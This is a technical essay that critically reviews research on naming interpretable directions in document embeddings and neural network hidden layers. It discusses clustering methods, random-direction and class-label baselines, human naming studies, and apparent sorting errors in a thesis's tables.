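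Suppose the first seed is "horror", and the cosine similarities to it are 0.8 for "creepy", 0.1 for "war" and −0.3 for "funny". The next seed is "funny", because its similarity is lowest. If "war" has a similarity of −0.1 to "funny", its highest similarity to either seed is 0.1, and it becomes the third seed. "Creepy" is too close to "horror" to become a seed, so it joins the "horror" group. Ager says the aim is to choose seeds as close to right angles as possible, but the rule selects opposite directions first where they exist.

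The choice of seeds matters a lot because they never change. Ager found that the method can miss an important feature if no related word becomes a seed, and compared it with k-means, a standard algorithm that can correct a poor start. The user first scales all directions to length 1 and chooses the number of clusters. The algorithm picks a random direction as the first centre, then picks the others at random, favouring directions far from the existing centres. It assigns each direction to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. The final centres are the new feature directions. A second run can give different clusters because the start is random, so a cluster that keeps reappearing is more reliable.

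With either method, the analyst has to decide how many clusters to use. Alshaikh, Bouraoui and Schockaert (2020), in *Hierarchical Linear Disentanglement of Data-Driven Conceptual Spaces*, used affinity propagation, which determines the number as it runs. Every direction starts as a possible representative of a cluster. For each pair of directions, the algorithm repeatedly updates how well one would represent the other compared with rival candidates, and how much support that candidate has from the remaining directions, until a few representatives remain. The analyst still influences how many remain through a setting called the preference. Alshaikh and colleagues report better results than with the older clustering method. They also noticed that irrelevant words tended to fall into a few clusters, which makes them easy to discard.

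They also changed the last step. They fitted a new classifier to separate documents containing at least one of the cluster's words from all other documents, and found that this worked better than averaging the cluster's directions. The two methods weight the words differently. An average counts "gory" and "bloody" equally if both directions have length 1. But if "bloody" is much more common, most of the new classifier's positive examples contain it, so it has more influence on the result.

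### Names from words and documents

The simplest way to make a label clearer is to add the words with the most similar directions, as in Ager's "horror (scares, scary)". This doesn't change the direction or how it ranks the documents. Clustering also gives a longer label, but it replaces the direction with a new one, which may rank the documents differently.

Neighbouring words can show which meaning of a word a direction follows. In film reviews, Ager found "numbers" in a cluster with "singing", "songs", "dance" and "broadway", so it refers to musical numbers rather than mathematics. Neighbouring words can also show that the obvious reading is wrong. The neighbours of "courage" were words like "students", "teacher", "schools" and "overcome", so that direction seems to rank films by how much they resemble stories of inspiring teachers. A war film about brave soldiers might rank quite low.

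In the newsgroups, "skepticism", "chastity", "intellect" and "shameful" scored well in two different embeddings, and Ager considers the words the embeddings share relevant to the task. The words come from the signature of one frequent contributor, whose posts ended with a maxim about skepticism as the chastity of the intellect. The nearest neighbours of "skepticism" were a radio call sign and a run-together email address; without them, the word would look like a topic of debate.

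Clustering can also blur a clear feature. In Ager's example, "cute" is added to a cluster of "romance" and "love". Reviewers use "cute" for both romantic films and films about animals, so the merged direction becomes worse at finding romances and slightly better at finding animals. Derrac and Schockaert's wine clusters include a clearer failure, in which "grape juice" shares a group with "terrible" and "a very good price". It is therefore useful to keep the separate term directions and compare their rankings with the cluster's.

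The top-ranked documents can also suggest a name for a feature, and Ager lists them beside the words for some features. They can reveal problems that are hard to see from the words alone, for instance if several cheerful films rank near the top for a cluster of words about fear. But people are good at finding something that a handful of documents have in common, so a name based on those documents may be wrong too.

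### Random directions

Researchers had been interpreting single units in image classifiers by looking at the images that activated them most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did the same for random directions, and the images again seemed to belong together. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for another shared a rounded stroke at the top. They found the same effect with photographs in a larger network.

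These were images, and the researchers judged the similarity by eye, but there is reason to expect something similar with text. If similar documents lie close together, the documents furthest out in any direction will often come from the same neighbourhood. Their resemblance then reflects the layout of the space more than the meaning of the direction. Term directions are partly protected against this problem because their names come from words before anyone looks at the ranking, but names made up after reading the top documents have no such protection. In a fair test, people would name a mix of fitted and random directions from their top documents without knowing which were which.

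Alshaikh and colleagues compared random directions with features from clusters of words by training depth-1 decision trees, which split the data once, on a single feature. They used between 100 and 2,500 random directions, choosing the number that worked best. The table shows the F1 scores for both kinds of features in spaces made by multidimensional scaling.

| Category to predict | Random directions | Cluster features |
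|---|---|---|
| Genre of a film | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Plot keyword of a film | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Type of place (Foursquare) | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Country of an organisation | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Country of a building | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Words clearly helped find directions for countries. For film genres they did not help at all on this measure, and for places the random directions did slightly better. With hundreds of random directions available, a tree is likely to find one that points roughly towards horror films. Unlike the random directions, the cluster features come with names, but a good score in a small tree does not show that the names are right, or even that the words were needed.

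### Documents that top too many rankings

Sometimes a few unusual documents appear at the top of many unrelated rankings, because the dot product $v\cdot x$ depends on how far $x$ lies from the origin as well as on its direction. If $v$ has length 1, a typical horror film at distance 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the "scary" direction scores 0.9, while an odd film at distance 5 with a similarity of only 0.3 scores 1.5. The odd film may top the rankings for "political" and "musical" for the same reason. To find such films, one can count how often each document appears in the top ten across all features.

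Ager, Kuželka and Schockaert (2018) argue in *Modelling Salient Features as Directions in Fine-Tuned Semantic Spaces* that there is an inherent trade-off between representing similarity and representing features as directions. Most embedding methods try to place similar documents close together, so a document unlike any other ends up far from the rest.

Their remedy is to adjust the space after finding the features. For each cluster of words, they create a target ranking of the documents by how strongly the words are associated with each one, measured by pointwise mutual information, the quantity behind PPMI. A small neural network then learns new positions for the documents so that the rankings along the feature directions better match these targets. This requires only word counts, not labels. Ager tested it on newsgroups, films, types of place and the sentiment of film reviews, and reports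 that it improved the rankings in most cases and gave better results when classifiers used the features as input.

Fine-tuning is less suitable for finding out what a trained classifier has learned. The classifier computes its answer from the original activation vectors, so a feature that appears only after someone has moved the points may have nothing to do with what it learned. The targets also come from word counts, so fine-tuning has the same problem with films whose reviewers wrote "creepy". Fortunately, outliers should be less extreme in the hidden layers of Ager's networks than in the input embeddings. Tanh keeps every coordinate between −1 and 1, so no point in a 100-dimensional layer can be more than 10 units from the origin.

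### Features that hold only within a subgroup

A space can contain a feature even when the words for it score low. Alshaikh and colleagues give the example of left-wing political organisations. Words such as "political" and "party" separate political organisations from the rest quite well, but "democratic" and "left-wings" separate poorly across the whole collection because the distinction makes sense only among political organisations. Scoring every word on all documents would therefore discard these words.

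Their solution is to repeat the procedure within each feature. They take the documents that the classifier for "political" puts on the positive side, fit new term directions using only these, and cluster the words that separate them. They lower the minimum kappa from 0.3 to 0.1, since the differences within a subgroup are often subtle. A sub-feature direction $s$ may still point partly along the main feature $f$. In one version of the method, they remove the overlap by subtracting it:

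$$s'=s-\frac{s\cdot f}{f\cdot f}\,f$$

For films, a second round of fitting split the feature "gore, gory" into sub-features for zombies, serial killers and the supernatural. It also split "delightful, cute", which had mixed quite different films, into sub-features that separated romances from musicals, Disney films and children's adventures.

Adding the sub-features raised the depth-1 scores for film genres and types of place from 0.36 to 0.43, above those for the random directions. Scores for the countries of organisations and buildings hardly changed, probably because the main features already captured them. Arranging the original directions into a hierarchy without refitting them reached only 0.38 for genres, so most of the improvement came from fitting directions within the subgroups. The gains were smaller and less regular in spaces made with Doc2Vec, a neural embedding method.

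The label of a sub-feature needs to state which inputs the direction was fitted to. The "zombie" direction, for example, can be used to score any film, but it was fitted only to gory ones, so its ranking of romantic comedies may be meaningless.

### Asking people whether the names fit

In 2015, Derrac and Schockaert asked online workers to judge the labels they had given to directions. For each ordered pair of the 50 most popular films, workers saw four statements of the form "this film is more related to X than that one" and chose the best. The four terms used for X came from the most closely aligned term direction, the most closely aligned cluster, the Tag Genome (a system built on tags that people had assigned to films), and the difference in PPMI weights. At least five people judged each of the 2,450 pairs.

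| Answer | Votes |
|---|---|
| Tag Genome | 6,563 |
| Cluster | 2,393 |
| Single term direction | 2,339 |
| PPMI difference | 789 |
| None of them | 1,060 |
| Don't know | 3,025 |

The directions did much better than raw word weights but clearly worse than tags chosen by people. Workers could pick only one answer, so the votes don't measure how many labels were acceptable. For 1,544 pairs, at least one worker preferred the Tag Genome and at least one other preferred a direction, so the directions often gave a reasonable answer.

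In some of the failures, only the name was wrong. The cluster method used "second viewing" to describe how *Inception* differs from *Braveheart*, although the same cluster contained "intriguing", "enigmatic" and "a puzzle", any of which would have been better. The method chose the term with the highest kappa among those in the film's reviews. Derrac and Schockaert suggest choosing the one with the highest PPMI weight for the film instead.

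*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) separates the quality of a name from the quality of the word list it describes. People first named a list after seeing only its words. Others then rated five names for the same list without knowing their sources: two written by people, one by a language model, and two decoys taken from related concepts. The real names are too vague if the decoys score just as well, and the list itself is the problem if people cannot agree on any name.

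A name that sounds right may not tell people how to apply it. Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) borrow a standard from social science in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*. Two annotators who have only a feature's written definition must independently label the same texts and agree with a kappa of at least 0.70. The paper also requires that a feature not simply paraphrase the category it helps to predict.

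The threshold limits how often annotators can be wrong. Suppose half the texts have the feature and each annotator independently mislabels a share $\eta$ of the texts. The kappa between them is then $(1-2\eta)^2$, so a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to an error rate of about 8%. This calculation fails if the annotators share a misunderstanding, because they will then agree on the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues use language models as annotators during their search for features. For some features of science and technology news, kappa was about 0.36 higher between two models than between two people. In an audit with 232 human raters, the features found this way still produced more agreement than those of a comparison method.

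Their features consist of a definition and the labels that follow from it, but a direction ranks documents regardless of its name, so testing a "scary" direction takes an extra step. Two people could label a few hundred films without seeing the ranking, using a definition such as "most reviewers found it frightening". If they agree, the definition is clear, and one can then check whether the films they labelled as frightening rank higher than the others. Horror comedies and frightening documentaries are again the most useful films to include.

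A name also has to distinguish its feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines a set of 722 features from language models, 101 of which an expert had labelled "plural nouns". *DECODE* (2026) describes a problem that an expert noticed only by comparing two features side by side. One responded to the word "state", and the other to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not to "state". Each explanation was accurate by itself, but the boundary between the two features didn't correspond to any sensible concept.

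## What training changed in networks for films, places and newsgroups

After naming the directions in a hidden layer, researchers can compare them with the directions in the network's input to see what training changed. Ager made this comparison for networks that assign genres to films, categories to types of place, and discussion groups to newsgroup posts. For newsgroups, one of the two networks clearly developed more useful features. The results for films and places are harder to interpret, partly because several tables in Ager's thesis seem to contain errors.

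### Three collections and two networks

The film collection has 13,978 films and 23 genres, and the newsgroup collection has 18,302 documents from 20 groups. The place collection covers types of place, such as "jazz club" or "airport", each described by tags from photographs on the website Flickr. Only 391 place types belong to one of the nine categories used by Foursquare, a guide to city venues, so a test set of one-third contains about 130. Ager did not expect high scores with so few place types, but included them because the results are easy to read.

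Each network predicts all the categories of its task at once. A network that only classified reviews as positive or not could discard most of the information in its input, whereas training to recognise 23 genres favours keeping much more of it.

For each collection, Ager gave NNET-U the embedding whose term directions had worked best in depth-3 trees, and gave NNET-B PPMI weights. For both networks, Ager kept the 1,000 directions with the highest NDCG and clustered them. Ager then trained depth-3 trees to predict the true categories from either the term directions or the cluster features. The trees' scores therefore measure how useful the features are for the task, not how closely the trees follow the network.

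Ager preferred tanh to ReLU partly because the directions in tanh networks looked more meaningful. The finding that hidden layers contain meaningful directions is therefore partly a result of choosing networks that have them, which limits what the experiment can show about networks in general.

### How well the trees did

The table gives the F1 scores on the test documents.

| | Films | Places | Newsgroups |
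|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine on an input embedding | 0.532 | 0.630 | 0.628 |
| NNET-U itself | 0.559 | 0.563 | 0.628 |
| NNET-B itself | 0.435 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
| Trees on term directions: input embedding | 0.493 | 0.508 | 0.537 |
| Trees on term directions: NNET-U | 0.505 | 0.461 | 0.510 |
| Trees on term directions: NNET-B | 0.502 | 0.522 | 0.665 |
| Trees on cluster features: input embedding | 0.506 | 0.544 | 0.513 |
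| Trees on cluster features: NNET-U | 0.472 | 0.542 | 0.478 |
| Trees on cluster features: NNET-B | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.683 |

On newsgroups, trees with NNET-B's cluster features scored 0.683, compared with 0.513 for clusters from the input embedding and 0.674 for the network itself. NNET-B took PPMI weights as input rather than this embedding, so those weights are a better baseline. Earlier in the thesis, depth-3 trees that used the weights directly scored 0.444, and a linear support vector machine that used all of them scored 0.613.

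NNET-B therefore beat a linear classifier with the same kind of input by about 0.06, while the trees scored 0.24 higher with NNET-B's cluster features than with single words. A classifier that could combine thousands of words already had most of the information. Training seems mainly to have gathered that information into a few directions, so that a tree needed only three questions, though directions that merely follow the categories would have the same effect.

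A tree with three questions can beat the network that supplied its features. Ager notes this for newsgroups, but the gap is much larger for films, where the trees scored 0.502 and NNET-B scored 0.435. This may be because F1 depends on the threshold for assigning a category. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 films are horror films, and that a network labels a film as horror only when its score is above 0.5. If it finds 15 of them and wrongly flags 3 other films, its F1 is 0.44. With a lower threshold, the same network might find 30 and wrongly flag 30, which raises its F1 to 0.55 although its ranking of the films hasn't changed. Training the trees could set new thresholds and give extra weight to rare categories, so their higher scores don't show that they had more information than the network or used it better.

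NNET-U's features scored lower than the input embedding's in five of six comparisons, and the only gain was 0.012, for term directions on films. The network itself did better than a linear classifier on films, so training improved its answers there without giving the small trees much better features. Ager's summary, that features from the networks do as well as those from the input embeddings or better, fits NNET-B better, since its features did so in five of the six comparisons and were only slightly behind in the sixth.

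The comparison may be somewhat unfair to NNET-U. The input embedding's newsgroup scores match, to three decimals, those from an earlier experiment in which Ager tuned the number of words and the measure for selecting them. Ager fixed these settings for the hidden layers. Most of the losses are between 0.03 and 0.05, which tuning might recover. The thesis also gives only one score for each combination, with no repeated training runs. The test set has about 130 places, so a few different answers could change the order of the scores for places.

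### Refined features and new ones

Ager concludes that NNET-U mostly refines features that its input embedding already has, while NNET-B can find new ones. Part of the evidence is a comparison of the 2,000 highest-scoring film words in each space. The input embedding's list had 14 words that appeared in neither of the other two, NNET-U's had 19, and NNET-B's had 770.

The 19 words may be only part of what NNET-U added, because the count leaves out any word that is also in NNET-B's list. Both networks learned to recognise the same genres, so useful new words could well appear in both lists. Given the three counts, NNET-U's list could contain anywhere from 19 to 631 words that are not in the input embedding's list. The top of that range is implausible because it would leave almost no words common to all three lists, but the true number could easily be several times 19. Comparing NNET-U's list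 directly with the input embedding's would give the exact number.

The words also complicate the conclusion. NNET-U's 19 words include "possessed", "wartime", "robots" and "mysteries", which look like useful additions for horror, war films, science fiction and mysteries. Those listed for NNET-B include "unlike", "efforts", "impression" and "suppose", which have no obvious connection with any genre. Ager thinks NNET-B overfitted the film reviews, meaning it learned accidental details of the training documents. Its film vocabulary had 100,000 words, about twice the size of its newsgroup vocabulary, and its score on films was poor.

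Some of the 770 words may have nothing to do with training, because NNET-B differs from the input embedding in its starting point, size and random initial weights as well as in what it learned. An untrained copy of NNET-B would make a useful control, because any words that are already easy to separate in the copy did not become so through what the network learned about genres.

### Why mailing-list words survived

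The mailing-list words "listinfo", "robomod" and "mailing" were the three highest-scoring film words in the input embedding. They were also the top three in NNET-U, although the network had trained only on genres. Ager takes this as a sign that training does not make a clear direction less clear, even one that is irrelevant to the task.

NNET-U's design makes this outcome likely whatever the words mean. Before applying tanh, the hidden layer computes $y=Wx+c$, where $x$ is the film's input vector, $W$ is a table of weights and $c$ is a list of constants. The layer is as large as its input, so $W$ is square, and a square table of trained weights almost always has an inverse. For any direction $v$ in the input embedding, there is then a direction $u$ in the new space with

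$$u\cdot y=v\cdot x+u\cdot c,\qquad u=(W^{\top})^{-1}v$$

The last term is the same for every film, so $u$ ranks the films as $v$ did. Before tanh is applied, the layer therefore preserves every ranking. Tanh then distorts the space, most strongly where values are large, but it preserves the order of the films along each coordinate. Removing the "listinfo" direction would not help the network, since it can classify without using that direction.

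NNET-B has to be more selective because it compresses a very large number of word weights into 100 units. Its 11 highest-scoring film words include "horror", "westerns", "documentary" and "comedies", which are close to the names of genres, and none of the 11 comes from a mailing list. Irrelevant words may therefore survive in NNET-U more because of the size of its layer than because of how training treats irrelevant information.

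### The features that the trees asked about first

For each category, Ager lists the feature in the tree's first question. The newsgroup lists support the idea that NNET-B formed broader features. For computer graphics, the input embedding's cluster contains only "povray" and "raytracing", which both refer to one way of producing images. NNET-B's cluster includes "pbmplus", "colormap" and "pixmap", which cover more of the subject. The input embedding also has the same cluster of biblical words for the groups on Christianity and on religion in general, whereas NNET-B has a separate cluster for each.

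Other entries fit less well. To recognise posts about Macintosh hardware, the input embedding's tree tests for "centris" and "lciii", two Macintosh models. NNET-B's tree tests a cluster that contains "democrats", "emissions", "helicopters" and "tribes". The tree may use a low score on this feature to rule out posts about politics, but the lists do not include the thresholds. A feature used this way can help the tree without showing how the network recognises posts about Macintosh hardware.

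For films, NNET-U seems to have gained some features and lost others. The input embedding had no good cluster for adventure films, so its tree used the animation cluster instead. NNET-U had an "adventure" cluster, but its animation cluster had become a mixture of words about voices and recording. Its cluster for historical films was also less clear than the input embedding's "events, accuracy, accurate, facts, confusing". Ager suggests that rearranging the space to improve one feature disrupted others, which would explain why the trees did no better overall. But if the clusters came from k-means, they could also differ by chance. Clustering each space several times would show whether the changes are larger than this variation.

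In the place collection, some of the features with the highest scores have the least helpful names. NNET-B's tree for food begins with the single word "dolphins", and the places that rank highest on this feature are a football field, a training camp, a strait, a baseball stadium and a continent. The word probably refers to both the animal and the Miami football team. The tree for shops begins with "cloister". These features may again work by exclusion, or they may fit a few training examples by chance, which is a real risk with so few places.

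A feature for travel and transport is easier to understand from its top places than from its label. The label is three tags for one model of Panasonic camera, while the top places are a railroad tunnel, a terminal, an airport tram, a railroad signal and a railroad yard. These places fit the category well, but a person who saw only the label would probably have discarded the feature.

### Signs of errors in the tables

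To show how training changed the film features, Ager lists the 27 words whose NDCG fell most and the 27 whose NDCG rose most between the input embedding and each of the two networks. All 54 entries for falling scores begin with a letter from u to z, among them "zoom", "wimpy", "yup" and "zombies", although fewer than one English word in ten does. Of the 54 entries for rising scores, 49 begin with a, b or c. A word's first letter is unrelated to film genre, so the pattern is very unlikely to reflect what the networks learned.

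A likely explanation is that one list of scores was sorted by size and the other alphabetically by word. Suppose that "abandons", "horror" and "zombies" score 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7 in the input embedding, and that training changes nothing. If someone sorts the network's scores from highest to lowest and matches them to the words in alphabetical order, "abandons" gets 0.8, "horror" gets 0.7 and "zombies" gets 0.2. "Abandons" then seems to have gained 0.6 and "zombies" to have lost 0.5. In the thesis's list for NNET-B, "abandons" is among the largest gains and "zombies" among the largest losses.

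A similar mismatch could explain the list for NNET-U. If the input embedding's scores were the ones out of order, running from lowest to highest, the largest apparent gains would go to words early in the alphabet that score well in NNET-U, such as "animation", "adventure" and "comedies". This would also explain why "listinfo" appears, since it begins with a later letter but has the highest score of all. "Listinfo" was already the top word in the input embedding, so it is unlikely to have had one of the largest real gains. Only the original scores could confirm this explanation.

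Several of Ager's conclusions depend on these lists. One is that NNET-U makes genre words easier to separate and irrelevant words harder to separate, which is the main direct evidence that it refines existing features. Another is that NNET-B promoted irrelevant words such as "attends", "adds" and "foray". Little other direct evidence supports either conclusion. In the separate rankings of top film words, "horror" moves from seventh place in the input embedding to fifth in NNET-U, and "animation" enters in ninth place. Both changes are consistent with refinement, but small.

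The top newsgroup words look suspicious too. The lists for the input embedding, NNET-U and NNET-B all contain the run "vol", "volt", "voltage", "volume", "volumes", "voluntary", "volvo". Seven alphabetical neighbours are very unlikely to appear together in three rankings by quality. Tied scores or another sorting error could produce such a run, and in either case the lists provide little evidence of which newsgroup features are clearest.

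A different kind of fault seems to affect a comparison of places. For 14 words that score well in all three spaces, Ager lists the two most similar words and the five top-ranked places. The entries for the input embedding and NNET-B are identical in all 14 rows, including the order of the places. NNET-U was trained directly on the input embedding, yet it shares only 45 of the 70 top places with them. NNET-B starts from word counts, so it is unlikely to match all 70, and one set of entries is probably a copy of the other.

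The repeated entries probably belong to the input embedding. "Cuesta", a kind of ridge, is among the top five places for "palazzo", "rent", "champions", "cielo" and "drummer", as an outlier in an unbounded space might be. In NNET-U, where tanh limits how far out a point can lie, "cuesta" appears only for "cielo", the Spanish and Italian word for sky. If this is right, the thesis contains no rankings of places for these words in NNET-B, and Ager's remark that NNET-B stayed close to the input embedding is left unsupported. The input embedding can still be compared with NNET-U, where many of the same places rank at the top after training but "cuesta" appears less often.

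If these problems arose only when the tables were put together, they should not affect the F1 scores, because a tree uses the numbers along each direction and its output does not depend on the direction's name. The counts of 14, 19 and 770 words are less reliable because they depend on matching scores to words correctly.

### Networks trained without categories

The thesis also examines autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their own input and so need no categories. Ager, Kuzelka and Schockaert (2016) first presented this work in a workshop paper, *Inducing symbolic rules from entity embeddings using auto-encoders*. They used denoising autoencoders, which learn to recover a clean input from a version with random noise added. After training one, they used its hidden layer as the input to the next. Ager expected each step to replace specific information with something more general,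 because the network has to fill in what the noise obscures.

The first input was a 200-dimensional film embedding, and the four hidden layers had 200, 100, 50 and 25 units. The table gives the F1 scores of depth-3 trees that use cluster features from each layer. The last column shows how often the first word in a cluster's label occurs in the reviews, averaged over the clusters.

| Layer | Units | Genres | Plot keywords | Age ratings | Frequency of first word |
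|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 200 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 23,298 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 29,984 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 37,277 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 41,952 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 36,489 |

Nearly all of the loss on genres happens at the first hidden layer, which is as large as the input, so the shrinking of the later layers cannot be the main cause. The noise is a more likely cause. Its standard deviation was 0.6 in each of the 200 coordinates, so its typical length was 0.6 × √200, or about 8.5. The film embedding was built from dissimilarities that range only from 0 to 1. Unless Ager enlarged the coordinates first, the noise was far larger than the distances between the films, and the network could recover at most the broadest differences between them. Ager chose this noise level because more noise seemed to give meaningless directions and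 less noise changed little.

The names of the features changed as well. In the first layer, the words closest to "gore" were "zombie" and "zombies"; in the fourth, they were "budget" and "effects". "Society" and "relationship" became prominent in the fourth layer, while an autoencoder without noise still had "horror" and "thriller" there. Ager interprets this as a move towards more abstract properties and cites the words' rising frequency as support, since a word like "society" applies to many more films than "zombie" does.

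But common words would also rise to the top if the layers were simply losing information. Ager built these clusters from the words with the highest kappa, and kappa tends to favour common words. In the earlier example, a classifier with the same error rates for both words had a kappa of 0.36 for the rare word and 0.75 for the common one. Suppose noise makes both directions equally worse, so the classifier finds 70% of the films with each word instead of 80%, and wrongly flags 20% of the others instead of 5%. Kappa falls to 0.09 for the rare word but only to 0.50 for the common one. So rare words would drop out of the list even though the layer had learned nothing new.

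Selecting fewer words in the deeper layers may add to the effect. Ager set the kappa threshold so that each layer had twice as many candidate words for starting clusters as dimensions, which gives 400 for the input and 50 for the fourth layer. If the words with the highest kappa are also the most common, a shorter list will have a higher average frequency even in an unchanged space. However, list length cannot explain the rise in average frequency from 23,298 to 29,984 at the first hidden layer, which had as many words as the input. The genre scores also fell most at that layer, which fits a loss of information at least as well as it fits abstraction.

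Common words are not necessarily abstract. The fourth layer's features also include "amazon", with "bought" and "copy", and "army", with "disc" and "studio". These seem to come from comments about buying films and about DVD editions. Ager acknowledges that the deeper layers are noisier and suggests that this explains the drop in frequency at the last layer.

To test the two explanations against each other, one could reduce the film embedding to 100, 50 and 25 dimensions with a standard method such as principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the films vary most. If the best-separated words became just as common as they did in the autoencoders, there would be no need to suppose that the autoencoders had learned more abstract properties. The test should use the same number of words for every layer.

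### Rules that connect one layer to the next

To describe how features in one layer relate to those in the next, Ager used a program called JRip, which learns "if–then" rules from examples. It received each film's position in the rankings of one layer, as a percentile, and had to predict which films would rank near the top for a feature in the next layer. One of its rules was:

*If a film is in the top 6% for "scares" and the top 8% for "blood", but not in the top 22% for "funniest", then it ranks high for "gore" in the next layer.*

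The rule covered 391 films and was right about 330 of them, or 84%. The condition about "funniest" presumably excludes horror comedies. Ager gives the top 2% as an example of ranking high, but that would be only about 280 of the 13,978 films, fewer than the rule covered, so the cut-off here must have been a larger percentage. The conditions also overlap heavily. If "scares" and "blood" were unrelated, only about 67 films would be in the top 6% for one and the top 8% for the other.

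This rule makes sense, but it may describe films in general rather than how the autoencoder transforms them from one layer to the next. Frightening and bloody films tend to be gory in any reasonable film space, so a similar rule might predict the "gore" ranking equally well within a single layer. Several other rules nearly repeat their inputs, such as one that predicts "horror" from "horror", "creepy" and "scares" in the previous layer.

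Some rules are harder to accept as explanations. In one pair, films that rank high for "emotions" and "actions" in one layer rank high for "emotions" in the next. Films that rank high for "emotions" and "journey" in that next layer then rank high for "adventure" in the layer after it. This could be a sensible account of adventure films, or "adventure" could have lost its usual meaning by the fourth layer. The films that rank highest for "adventure" would help to decide which, but they are not listed with the rules.

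Ager selected the published rules from a much larger number because they were accurate, covered at least 200 films and were interesting. They illustrate what such rules look like but do not show how well a typical rule works. The thesis also reports no test of the rules on films that JRip had not seen.

### Reading a layer through its nearest documents

Another way to describe a hidden layer in words is to find documents that it places close together. For *Investigating the interpretability of hidden layers in deep text mining*, Raaijmakers, Sappelli and Kraaij (2017) trained networks with five hidden layers on six collections of short texts, including product reviews, film reviews and emails. At each layer, they matched every test sentence to the training sentence with the most similar activation vector. This method requires no word list or fitted directions.

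In one example, a customer writes of being very disappointed with a decision. At the first hidden layer, the nearest training sentence is from someone who is "very pleased" with a purchase, and at the second it is from another satisfied customer. From the third layer on, the nearest sentence is "very disappointed". This may be because the network's input was a sum of word vectors, which depend on the contexts in which words occur. "Pleased" and "disappointed" occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are similar, and the network has to learn that the difference matters for telling good reviews from bad ones.

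Raaijmakers and colleagues then measured how much the neighbours differed in meaning from the test sentences at each layer. They used the Word Mover's Distance, which is the smallest total distance between word vectors needed to turn the words of one text into the words of another. In three of the six collections, the distance rose significantly at each of the four steps between layers. It rose significantly at three steps for restaurant reviews, two for product reviews and only one for one set of film reviews.

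The differences between collections may largely reflect their size. The three collections with a significant rise at every step had between 3,656 and 10,662 texts, while the others had 1,000 each. For an effect of the same strength, the test statistic grows with the square root of the number of test examples. In the largest collection, the statistic for the first step was 9.28 with about 2,130 test sentences, which corresponds to about 2.8 with 200. The restaurant reviews had 200 test sentences and a value of 2.82, so the drift at this step may have been about equally strong in both.

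A document's nearest neighbours show which texts the network treats as similar, but not which properties they share. Two complaints may be close because both are negative, both are short, or both mention a delivery. A named direction singles out one property, though the name may be wrong.

To find examples that might explain the network's answers to users, Raaijmakers and colleagues also took the neighbours from all five layers and chose the one closest in meaning to the test sentence. This produced some convincing pairs, such as two differently worded requests for comments on a document. But the method selects examples because they resemble the test sentence, so they may come from a layer that had little to do with the network's answer. The researchers describe their results as anecdotal and say that people still need to evaluate them.

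The drift in meaning has the same two possible explanations as the autoencoders' common words. Deeper layers might group texts by a more abstract similarity, or they might just keep less information about each text. One could compare each neighbour with a random training sentence that has the same label. If the neighbours at the fifth layer are no closer in meaning to the original text than the random sentences are, there is little evidence that the layer groups texts by anything more specific than their label.

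## Ruling out directions that only restate the class label

Comparing documents with the same label is also useful for named directions. A network that learns to recognise horror films separates them from other films in its hidden layers. Every word that is common in horror reviews then becomes easier to separate, even if the network has learned nothing more specific about that word. Ager suggests that training might make "zombie" separable where the input separated only "blood", and that this would help the network recognise horror. But "zombie" could also become more separable if the layer stored only the genre, because most films with zombies are horror films.

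### How well the class alone predicts a word

Suppose that 10% of films are horror films, and that "scary" occurs in the reviews of 60% of them and 5% of the others. Imagine a layer that stores only whether each film is a horror film. The best a classifier can do with this layer is to answer "yes" for every horror film and "no" for the rest. For 1,000 films, the results are:

| | Contains "scary" | Does not | Total |
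|---|---|---|---|
| Horror (answer "yes") | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Other (answer "no") | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Precision is 60/100 and recall is 60/105, so F1 is 0.59. Accuracy is 0.915, and the accuracy expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.105 + 0.9 × 0.895 = 0.816, so kappa is (0.915 − 0.816)/(1 − 0.816) = 0.54. Derrac and Schockaert required a kappa of at least 0.5 for their main features, so "scary" would qualify in a layer that has no information about how scary any film is.

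For other words and classes, let $c$ be the share of documents in the class, $a$ the share of those that contain the word, and $b$ the share of the other documents that contain it. The word's overall share is $w = ca+(1-c)b$, and the class alone gives

$$F_1=\frac{2ca}{c+w},\qquad \kappa=\frac{2c(1-c)(a-b)}{c+w-2cw}$$

These formulas assume that the classifier outputs "yes" for the class. With Ager's weights, which give both groups of documents the same total weight, it does so whenever the word is more common in the class than in the whole collection. The table shows the formulas' results for four invented words.

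| Share of horror films with the word | Share of other films | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 60% | 5% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The baseline differs so much between words that no single threshold can replace it. For example, a kappa of 0.5 would be impressive for the third word but poor for the first.

The films in Ager's dataset have 23 genres, and one film can have several. One can fit the same kind of linear classifier with only the genre labels as input, coded as 23 zeros and ones for each film, and score it on the same test films. A term direction should count as evidence that the layer encodes more than genre only if it beats this score by more than the variation between repeated fits.

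### What the input already contained

A direction that beats the class-only baseline may not be a result of training. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), using networks that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help these networks tell the categories apart. They trained others on the same number of ordinary pairs for comparison.

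They then trained a small classifier to read the tense of new sentences from each network's sentence vectors. For one type of network, the classifier was right 82.8% of the time after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing would give 50%. They did the same for two other properties, whether the subject was singular and whether the object was singular. Across four types of network and all three properties, the classifier's accuracy never differed by more than three percentage points between the two kinds of training.

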